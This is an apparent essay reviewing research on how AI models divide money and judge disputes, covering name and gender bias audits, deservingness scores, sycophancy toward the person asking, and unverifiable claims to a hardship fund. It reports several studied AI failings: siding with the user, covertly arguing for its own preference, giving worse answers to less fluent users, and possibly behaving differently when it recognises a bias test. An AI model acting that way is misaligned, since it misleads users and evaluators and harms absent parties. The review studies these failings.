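Lukk gives each model a score for "deservingness alignment", a name that is easy to misread. The score uses four pairs of causes, such as structural and self-caused, and calculates for each pair

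d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ is the average outcome for the cause that surveys suggest people favour, M₂ is the average for the other cause, and SD measures how much outcomes typically vary, with the same value for every model. A model's score is its average d when it ranks appeals and divides money in open comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 1.33 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowest at 0.46. On the money task, a model that always split equally would get 0.

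The study has no human baseline for a model's score to match. Lukk took the expected direction of each gap from survey research like van Oorschot's, but nobody has asked people to divide $10,000 among these letters. Because SD is fixed, a model that doubled all its penalties for fault would double its score, even if that made it harsher than any person would be.

A high score therefore means that a model leans strongly in the same direction as the public, not that the model is just. Someone who agrees with Anderson might prefer the model with the lowest score. Lukk gives the same warning and worries about models that punish people for stigmatised causes.

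### Rating alone and ranking side by side

Names had small effects, but the direction of those effects depended partly on the task. When the models rated appeals one at a time on the five-point scale, they scored appeals with Black names 0.09 points higher than those with White names, those with Hispanic names 0.06 higher and those with Asian names 0.05 higher. Gender made no detectable difference to the ratings.

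When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian names ranked an average of 0.067 places below White names, or about one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic names ranked 0.044 places below White names, but that difference could be due to chance, and Black names did about as well as White ones. Lukk concludes that an audit's format can change the direction of the measured bias. That holds for these results, but the reversal is clear only for Asian names.

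Lukk's ranking instructions also did not allow ties, so a model that rated four identical letters equally urgent had to put them in some order or break the format. Models gave ties in 6.8% of the open comparisons by race and 13.6% of those by gender. Counting these ties as equal treatment barely changed the result.

### Equal splits that disappear

The money task allows equal treatment, and in open comparisons by race or gender, the median model split the 10,000 dollars equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the clearest exception, splitting equally in only about a third of the sets that varied race. In disguised comparisons, the median rate of equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender.

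That fall could occur without bias, because the claimants in a disguised set have different problems and a model can reasonably decide that one is more urgent. The evidence of bias is the gap between names that remains after averaging over the stories. That gap was 121 dollars for race and 102 dollars for gender, three to four times as large as in the open comparisons.

Even those figures are probably too high. Each one averages the size of the models' gaps and ignores their direction, so chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Chance can also produce larger gaps in the disguised sets, where shares vary, than in the open ones, where nearly everyone gets the same. Lukk's design doesn't include a placebo test, which would show how much of the gap is noise. The tester would use names from a single group, label them at random as if they came from several, and see how large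 a gap appears.

Why did the models split equally when only the names differed? Lukk offers three explanations.

The models may have recognised a bias test and given the answers a tester would probably want. Real charities hardly ever receive four identical letters from people with conspicuously different names.

Training may instead have taught the models to answer even-handedly when a prompt resembles published bias tests, without the models recognising anything. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found something similar with pronouns. Six openly available models were asked to continue sentences about people with features such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or was phrased like a test question, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss claim only that prompts with the usual features of a test change the answers, not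 that the models enter a distinct internal state.

The most charitable explanation is that the models were right. If names are irrelevant and the four letters are otherwise identical, each claimant should get $2,500, by the same reasoning that gave Ana and Ben $600 each.

Lukk notes that the models split equally in only 3% of the open comparisons by cause, and infers that they reserve equal splits for protected traits such as race. But the 3% figure can't count against the charitable explanation, because the cause of someone's hardship, unlike their name, may well be relevant. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs an irrelevant difference that has nothing to do with race or gender.

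Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, and allowed ties in the rankings. The models always tied otherwise identical applications whose names signalled different races. They also always tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to protected traits.

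This supports the charitable explanation but doesn't establish it. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier prompts and asked what each was for, the models described the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, the same rate as for the comparisons by race. The rate for disguised comparisons was 2%. Identical applications always came with a recognisable test, so we can't tell from the data which one produced the ties. Lukk thinks separating the explanations would require a model whose whole training process is public.

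Lukk also objects that a principle of equal treatment should still hold when the comparison is less obvious. That is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't refute the charitable explanation of the open comparisons. A caseworker could treat identical letters identically and still let a name decide a close call between different ones. Whichever explanation is right, an audit of only open comparisons provides very little evidence about those close calls.

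### Other audits of race and gender

Most audits of this kind use the correspondence experiment, a method from labour economics in which researchers submit the same application under different names, and these audits have produced conflicting results.

Lukk lists eight earlier audits. Four found bias against women or minorities, two found bias in favour of women and minorities, and two had mixed results. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including loans, public housing and organ transplants. The model was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The effect of race was much smaller when only a name signalled it, and for Black names it was no longer statistically significant.

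In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had eight models rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, one at a time. The models generally gave women and minority applicants moderately higher scores. Both results point in the same direction as Lukk's ratings by race, but they concern models long out of date.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people at a time. The two people had different documents, and each pair appeared twice with the gender labels swapped, so document quality can't explain a gender preference. For favourable outcomes, such as promotions and mortgages, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, and 54.1% when only the names signalled gender. For unfavourable ones, such as layoffs and evictions, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. Differences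 by ethnicity were tiny and disappeared when only names signalled it. Being listed first mattered about as much as being a woman, since the models picked the first candidate in 57.2% of the favourable cases. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report, but Rozado has released every prompt and answer.

The preference for women also appears outside American materials. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports it in five models that assessed Japanese résumés, even when they were prompted to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

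The newest audits have found less evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons by race and gender, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, how severe a patient's pain was and what to prescribe. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a similar correction. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise enough to rule out all but small differences, but those for opioid prescriptions were less precise, so larger differences remain possible.

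### Which disagreements the format explains

The effect of format is clearest when researchers keep the models and candidates the same and change only the context. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In a simple test with instructions to avoid bias, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed very little. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and no sign of the bias.

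This supports Lukk's point that simple tests can miss a disparity. The gaps they missed consistently favoured Black candidates and women, so a more realistic test does not necessarily reveal prejudice against minorities.

Audits can also conflict because they ask different questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be more willing to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and still recommend paying her less. An audit of such a model would find bias against men if it tested hiring and against women if it tested pay.

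In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found that all five models they tested, most of them older, estimated salaries about 1% to 3% higher for men. But besides the name, title and pronouns, the male and female résumés differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and this wording accounted for a good part of the gap.

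A model may also favour certain names when it has no other information. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and the models tended to pick the name more associated with white people. This result is not a reliable guide to how the same models would treat two full applications.

The difference between rating and ranking explains less than Lukk hoped. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. Black applicants still had a slight advantage of 0.047 points in hiring ratings, about half of what Lukk found. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the one Lukk found for Asian names, but the lending and triage data were not.

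When the same researchers gave Lukk's own letters to their five models, the ratings and rankings differed in the directions Lukk had reported, but both differences could have been due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something in those letters, or partly on the rule against ties. Side-by-side comparison also doesn't always hurt the group that does well in single ratings. Rozado cites an earlier study of résumés in which models preferred women when choosing between two candidates but were close to even-handed when assessing each candidate alone.

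Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model rather than the format. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models the same yes-or-no question about the same 24,024 pairs of applicants. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. All the models released since then either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. An audit of GPT-3.5 and an audit of a 2024 model could therefore reach opposite conclusions with identical prompts.

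Chance also explains some of the differences between patients. Young and Matthews recommend measuring how often a model changes its answer to an unchanged prompt before treating any difference as bias. In their study, the choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. Given the same cases, some configurations prescribed the higher opioid dose to the White male patient in 6% of their answers and others in as many as 93%.

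## Who is asking: party, agent, adviser or judge

Lukk's letters put the models in the position of a caseworker reading other people's appeals. People also ask models about their own disputes and their own money, and then the right answer depends partly on what they want the model to do for them.

In the version of the case where Ana's landlord is threatening to evict her, a sensible division gives her 900 dollars and Ben 300. Ben knows about the threat and says so. He might make any of three requests, and the charity might make a fourth.

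| Request | The model's job | May the answer favour Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks what split between him and Ana would be fair | Give a verdict to a party | No. Ana gets 900 dollars, as she would if she or the charity had asked |
| Ben asks for a letter that will get him as much as possible | Act as his agent | Yes, within limits. The letter can argue for 600 dollars or more but can't lie |
| Ben asks what to do with 300 dollars of his own savings | Advise him | Yes. He can pay his own bills or help his sister before he helps Ana |
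| The charity asks for a recommended division | Act as judge | No |

The letter doesn't violate invariance, because the sum Ben requests isn't a judgement about the fair division. Ana's fair share of the fund, y, stays at 0.75 whoever asks. The AI can open the letter with Ben's lost hours, choose the most sympathetic true details and leave Ana to make her own case. It can't invent a debt or tell the charity that Ana's landlord has backed down. If Ben asks halfway through the draft what he ought to get, the answer is still 300 dollars.

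Giving a verdict to a party is harder than judging for the charity, even though the answer is the same, because the party reading the verdict loses by it and may be paying for the model. A human judge who took a fee from one side would have to step down. A model can hardly turn away everyone with a stake in the answer, but it can point out that its verdict is based only on Ben's account.

### Favouring yourself and your family

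Ben's savings differ from the fund because they are his. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people may give their own interests extra weight, up to a point, even when they could do more good by not doing so. In a simplified form, Ben may keep his money if

G ≤ M × C

where C is what giving it away would cost him, G is the good it would do someone else, and M is a number greater than 1. Suppose M is 3. If the 300 dollars would do Ana twice as much good as it would do Ben, he may keep it, though a strict utilitarian would tell him to hand it over. If it would do her ten times as much good, he should give it to her. Scheffler doesn't say what M is, so a model can't calculate the answer for Ben. It can tell him that both choices are defensible when the gap is small.

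Bernard Williams thought even this much calculation could be out of place. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If the man's reason is that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Likewise, an adviser who makes Ben justify helping his sister ahead of a stranger has misunderstood his relationship with her.

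These permissions don't extend to the fund. Shelly Kagan objected to Scheffler in 1984 that a permission to weigh your own interests more heavily would also allow you to harm other people for gain. With M at 3, Ben could forge an eviction notice to move 300 dollars from Ana to himself, as long as she lost no more than three times what he gained. The obvious way to limit the permission is by other people's claims. Ana has a claim on money that donors gave for hardship, but at most a much weaker one on Ben's savings.

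An agent's permission to take sides comes from its role. In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), Charles Fried argued that a lawyer may put a client's interests first, much as a friend would. David Luban replied in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that one-sided advocacy is only as defensible as the system around it. Such advocacy works tolerably well when someone else speaks for the other side and a neutral person decides.

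The hardship fund meets those conditions if Ana has sent her own letter and the caseworker reads both, but not if the charity pays whoever writes best and Ana can't write well. The model can't fix the charity's procedure by changing how it writes Ben's letter, but it can refuse to mislead the caseworker, who has no other way of checking.

Hare's test also distinguishes between the roles. Ben can accept the rule "help whoever asks to press their case" when he imagines himself in Ana's position, because she could ask for a letter too. He would have trouble accepting "give more of the fund to whoever asks for a verdict", because it would cost him money whenever Ana asked first.

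### What people expect of a model that acts for someone

An agent can also be too greedy or too generous with what belongs to its client. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) studied what people consider appropriate when a person hands a distributive choice to a model.

In their first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every whole-pound way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. About half read that the dictator was a person who made the choice, and the others read that this person had delegated it to a language model. Raters used a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers converted to scores from −1 to 1. Raters could earn a 50-pence bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their private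 opinion.

Both groups rated the even split most appropriate. But the raters judged eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when the model made them, including every division that left the dictator with more than half. The effect is real but small. The largest gap, for giving the other person £4, was 0.21, less than a third of one step on the scale.

Even the £5 split scored 0.20 lower when the model chose it. Since an equal split exploits nobody, the raters probably objected partly to the delegation itself. This makes it harder to claim that people hold models to a higher standard of generosity.

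The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. For low offers, the ratings did not clearly differ by whether a person or a model had made the offer. When the offer gave the responder more than half, raters thought rejection was 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate if a model had made the offer. They did not generally object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

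Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be either ungenerous when it decides alone or so generous that it is unfair to the person it represents. The second half is more tentative, because the raters judged the rejection, not the offer. They may have felt that accepting £8 from someone's careless software would be taking advantage of its owner.

The ratings also measure beliefs about norms, and people may behave differently. The researchers cite a 2025 experiment with repeated games in which people were less likely to reject high offers from an AI than from a person, the opposite of what the ratings suggest. The study varied who made the decision but not what the delegator had asked for, so it doesn't show whether people would accept a hard bargain from a model whose client had requested one.

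### Do models side with the narrator?

Most of the evidence on verdicts given to a party comes from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide whether the writer was in the wrong. Few of the quarrels are about dividing money, but like Ben, the writer asks for a verdict on a dispute with someone who isn't there.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on posts from the forum. When readers had faulted the writer of a post, the models still cleared the writer in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, but a model that clears someone the forum blamed may just disagree with the forum's readers, who aren't always right.

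A better test gives the model both sides' accounts of the same conflict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts, using one version from the original writer and one from the opposing party. For each version, the model had to judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. The table shows how often it judged that neither narrator was. Developers reach a model through a programming interface (an API), while most people use the company's app or website.

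| Model | Cleared both, through the API (%) | Cleared both, in the consumer version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

For three of the four models, the version Ben would probably use sided with narrators about twice as often as the version a charity would build into its own software. The researchers can't say which feature of the consumer products causes the difference.

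These figures still overstate loyalty to the asker. The models had to answer yes or no, so clearing both people could reflect a consistent judgment that neither had done anything wrong. The two narrators also give different accounts. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night" with colleagues. Answers based on each account will favor its narrator, even if the models give no weight to who is asking.

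Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, removed the second problem by keeping one account and changing only the point of view. They compared a model's answer to a first-person post with its answer to a neutral third-person version. A model scores 1 when it is easier on the writer in the first person, 0 when it is harsher and 1/2 when the judgement is the same. The average is therefore

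S = 1/2 + (share of cases easier − share of cases harsher) / 2

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so on average they did not favour the narrator. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, scored 0.56, so it was easier on the narrator 12 percentage points more often than it was harsher. A score of 0.50 doesn't prove invariance, because a model that was easier in a fifth of cases and harsher in another fifth would get the same score as one whose judgements never changed.

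That kind of instability is common, at least in older models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on rewritten versions of 2,939 posts from the forum. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models answered the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%.

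The details don't support reading that second figure as evidence that the models side with the narrator. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts, but first-person versions that only dropped the forum's style and jargon changed 21.3%, even though the narrator was still asking. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the retelling. The changes also shifted blame from one party alone to "everyone" or "no one", rather than from the narrator to the other person. When the researchers added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the narrator slightly more.

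The narrator did fare better when nobody asked for a verdict. Given only the story, the same models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases and gave no verdict in 21%. When they had to choose a label, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. If Ben just describes his quarrel with Ana, he is much less likely to hear that he is wrong than if he asks directly.

The cleanest test of how who is asking affects a model's answer includes both parties' full statements in every prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 60 disputes they wrote over matters such as inheritances, loans and shared flats. They changed only the order of the statements and the labels "my side" and "their side", and averaged the results over the order.

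Both models tested favoured the user. Moving the "my side" label from one party to the other shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with a given party by 9.34 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 11,000. The shift was even larger in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4.1 also leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, but these errors don't offset the ones in the user's favour because they affect different people.

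Telling the models to be fair did not fix this. An instruction not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 favour the other party by 5.94. Showing the model a blind verdict worked better. To get one, the parties were relabelled with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and a fresh copy of the model judged the dispute. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 79% of the time, but more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). For a hardship fund, it would be simpler to use the blind verdict directly.

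The newer models that Isley and colleagues tested may do better, but their experiment never showed a model both accounts. Running Christian and Mazor's test on those models would show whether the label "me" still affects the answer when the model has heard both sides. Until then, it is safest to assume that current models are at least as vulnerable to a one-sided story as to the identity of the person telling it. Asking for Ana's account addresses the first problem, and removing the labels addresses the second.

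### Kind words and firm verdicts

A model can be gentle with Ben without giving him Ana's money. Isley and colleagues took replies that told a forum poster "you're in the wrong" and rewrote them to acknowledge the poster's view while keeping the verdict. The rewritten replies scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. The 200 people in the experiment preferred the gentler replies and expected posters to listen more to those replies, and this held among those who agreed that the poster was at fault.

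But asking a model to be gentle can change its judgement. When the researchers told models to be more receptive to the user's perspective, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model reached a judgement first and softened the wording afterwards, the scores stayed close to their original levels, at 0.48 and 0.50. In Ben's case, the model would settle on 300 dollars and then decide how to tell him.

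Advice that simply takes the user's side can harm the person who isn't in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who received such advice became less willing to repair a conflict, although they trusted the model more. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often.

An adviser can make the opposite mistake and push its own view. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes a user choosing between two ways of building software. The user was leaning towards one, but the model, Qwen3.8-27B, preferred the other when forced to pick. It argued well for the user's choice when asked to, but when asked to help the user decide, it argued for its own preference without disclosing it. That would be a serious fault in advice about Ben's savings, where Scheffler's permission leaves the decision to Ben.

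Models may also be too impartial to advise people about their families. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models predicted that people would report a relative less often. When asked what they would do themselves, the models mostly did what they judged to be right, which was nearly always to report. A charity wants an impartial judge, and impartiality may be right when the crime is a serious assault. But a model has no family to protect, so its own choice is weak evidence of how much loyalty it should allow Ben. The study also didn't test advice, and a model that would report a burglar might still tell Ben that it's fine to help his sister first.

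### The asker's name, education and English

So far we have considered only Ben's role. His name, level of education and way of writing can each also change the help he gets.

Suppose the charity turns Ben down and gives him 14 days to appeal. A housing lawyer and a tenant who left school at 15 may want this explained in different words, but both need to know about the deadline. Expertise can also change the substance, because the lawyer can use a legal argument that the tenant would need help to make. If either would be better off with the other's answer, the answers differ in more than style. Membership of a group is a ground for a different answer when a rule depends on it, as when a grant is only for disabled tenants. Otherwise, it is at best weak evidence of what someone wants, and the model can ask them.

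In 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied how ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. They found no difference in overall quality between groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. When asked for simple projects for "ECE", for example, the model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William. The abbreviation was ambiguous, and the name was poor evidence of its meaning.

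A low average across all conversations can hide larger gaps in those where money is at stake. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer, using 80,000 queries that were identical except for first names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher target salary for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. In an earlier experiment, where candidates stated their gender, the average gap was $2,408.

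The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate for. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no prompt mentioned children or preferences. When 500 American adults rated how well each item fitted a traditional caregiver or breadwinner, their ratings closely tracked the models' rankings.

One possible defense of the lower target is that employers punish women for asking for more. If that is the reason, the model's answer should include it and let the user decide whether to take the risk. A lower number with no explanation takes that decision away from her, and she can't see what number a man would have received.

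The hiring audits mostly found small gaps, or gaps in favour of women, so a model's record as a judge does not reliably predict the advice it gives. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) argues more generally that audits should vary the user's identity as well as the applicant's, since a conversation usually includes the user's name, dialect or background.

Models also give unequal advice outside America and on subjects other than salaries. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models gave men in India more comprehensive tax and estate planning, including trusts, and gave women narrower suggestions for saving tax. The models also directed women more often towards basic or traditionally feminine skills.

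Differences in how people ask for advice can lead to unequal outcomes. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated the lives of people who followed advice that a model gave in reply to real people's prompts. The simulated people ended up richer when the prompts came from men, people who knew more about finance, or people who had used AI before. Every group faced the same simulated luck with jobs and investments, so the difference came from the prompts and the replies to them. Treating identical prompts identically won't close this gap, because an AI can't advise on a debt that the user doesn't mention unless it asks.

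Less fluent writers can also get worse answers to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, varying the fluency of the English. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes but did reproduce weak vocabulary and organisation, and the least fluent prompts got noticeably worse text.

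That matters most when the model is an agent. If Ben writes awkward English and asks for a letter to the charity, matching his style gives him a weaker letter than a fluent applicant would get, and the caseworker may mistake the difference in writing for a difference in need. The model should keep Ben's facts and write the letter as well as it would for anyone else, then explain it to him in the English he finds easiest.

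## Why they ask: stated purposes that cannot be checked

The charity's 1,200 dollars has mostly been relief money so far, but it could go to the same two people for other reasons. Suppose a prompt contains these facts. Ana's landlord will evict her on Friday unless she pays 900 dollars. Ben recruited forty new members this year and Ana recruited twelve. In the spring, Ben lent the charity 800 dollars and Ana lent it 400, and the charity promised to repay them this month. The last sentence explains what the 1,200 dollars is for, and only that sentence changes between versions of the prompt.

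| What the money is | What settles the division | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for tenants in hardship | Need | 900 | 300 |
| The prize for the best recruiter | Performance | 0 | 1,200 |
| Repayment of the two loans | The agreement | 400 | 800 |

If the charity is repaying loans, it can ask Ben to wait for his money, but it can't decide on its own to pay Ana's rent with $500 it owes him. Williams and Walzer both thought that the purpose of a good helps determine who should get it. The purpose of a sum of money depends on who is paying whom, and why. A model that gives the same answer in all three cases is wrong in at least two of them.

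### Do models respond to the setting?

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide items fairly among two to ten recipients. The prompts described dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings after a parent's death, or machines among teams in a company. Each prompt listed what every item was worth to every recipient, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

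The setting made little difference to the models' divisions, which favoured the highest total value throughout. It arguably should have mattered, because a company usually wants its machines where they will produce the most, while siblings may care more that nobody feels cheated. With the basic prompt, the divisions reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value but scored only 17% to 36% on a measure of envy. That measure compares the value of the most envious recipient's share with the value of someone else's share after one item is removed from it. A score of 100% means that removing one item is enough to end anyone's envy. A standard fair-division algorithm scored 100% on envy and 86% on total value.

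This is weak evidence that models ignore purposes. Each prompt described the setting in one line and called for a "fair" division, without mentioning what the company or the family wanted. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a fuller description, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might change the result. Lukk's aid letters support this, since the models there changed their divisions considerably when the instructions included a criterion.

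The layout of the numbers mattered somewhat more than the setting. Listing everyone's values for one object at a time, instead of listing one person's values at a time, changes no facts, but it moved Claude and Gemini slightly towards the highest total. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of what it did to envy.)

Cookson and colleagues also stated the goal in three ways. They asked for a fair division, defined the envy criterion as a fairness rule, or posed the same criterion as a mathematical puzzle that mentioned neither fairness nor goods. Naming the criterion reduced envy, but the models still shifted towards the highest total value when some recipients valued everything much more than others did. The puzzle prevented this shift in GPT-4o and Gemini. Cookson and colleagues therefore recommend giving a model a mathematical objective without the word "fairness", so that it doesn't mix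 the criterion with its own idea of what is fair. This worked for two of three models, all from 2024, but Claude still favoured the highest total in the puzzle.

A charity could follow this advice by replacing "divide the money fairly" with Tesfatsion's rule of meeting urgent needs first and then splitting the rest equally. But a model may also follow such a rule where it makes no sense, such as when Ana's debt is too large for the fund to clear.

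In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) varied the setting more widely. They cast each model as one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure and told it what it had received. They then asked either whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. Each of the main models gave 1,500 answers, matched to those of 150 people who had each answered ten questions. The models agreed with the matching person 55% to 67% of the time.

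For five models, Han and colleagues then replaced the pirates with burglars, siblings, competitors, refugees or just "persons", and the treasure with a competition reward or disaster relief. The pattern of judgements held for most of these changes but not entirely for disaster relief, although they conclude that it holds across settings. The table shows how often each model accepted its share when it didn't know how the others had divided the rest. A "full quarter" is a share worth at least a quarter of the total to the model's character. A "near quarter" is worth less than that, but no less than the character could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst one.

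| Model | Full quarter, pirates (%) | Full quarter, refugees (%) | Near quarter, pirates (%) | Near quarter, refugees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 100 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 82 | 7 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 93 | 77 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98 | 0 | 5 |

As a refugee, Phi-4 became much harder to satisfy and Gemini 2.5 Flash much easier. Either change could be reasonable, since a refugee might settle for less because the others are desperate too, or hold out for more because a tent matters more than a trophy. But the prompt put dollar values on the tent and the food packets, just as it had on the treasure, and gave no facts about anyone's need, so a model had no basis for dividing by need. Han and colleagues acknowledge that need and merit are outside the scope of their study. Neither they nor Cookson and colleagues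 tested whether a model would switch from dividing by need to dividing by performance or agreement when only the purpose changes.

The decision the model was asked to make had a clearer effect. Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, models that could see everyone's shares mostly compared theirs with a quarter of the total or with what the others had. When asked whether to swap, they reasoned mainly about their own gain, unless they had no reason to envy anyone. People also answered the two questions differently, finding their share acceptable 73% of the time but declining to swap only 31% of the time. A caseworker who asks "Would Ana accept 600 dollars?" may therefore get an answer based on a different criterion from one who asks how to divide the fund. Han and colleagues suggest having the model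 report which criterion it used.

### A reason that nobody can check

The model can rely on the charity's explanation of what its own money is for. Ben's explanation is less reliable, because he gets 300 dollars if the money is relief and all 1,200 if it is the prize. The charity knows which it is, so the model can follow the system prompt or tell the caseworker to check. Claims of hardship are harder to check, because Ana knows whether her landlord has threatened her but the charity may not, and the model has only her word for it.

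Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses reasons people give that a model can't verify. The passage is about requests that might help someone do harm, such as asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, but most of its reasoning also applies to a claim on a fund.

Anthropic gives two reasons why an unverified explanation should still count. First, it changes how likely different interpretations of a request are. Second, someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows, so a model that acted sensibly on what it was told has behaved reasonably even if the explanation was false.

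The second reason is weaker for the hardship fund. If Ana invents the eviction, she is to blame, and perhaps the model isn't, but Ben is still 300 dollars short. So the model shouldn't treat paying a false claim as less harmful just because someone else would be at fault.

Anthropic also suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. Claude can't tell them apart and will treat them much the same way, so its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Most people who ask about household chemicals are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Some requests are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because those senders could do little damage or the rest would benefit so much.

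### How many claims have to be true?

Anthropic gives no formula, but a simple one captures this reasoning. Suppose many tenants tell the model that they will be evicted on Friday. Let p be the share who are telling the truth, B the benefit of believing a truthful tenant and C the cost of believing a false one. Compared with ignoring the claim, believing everyone gains B from each truthful tenant and loses C on each false one. The model should therefore accept the claim when

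pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

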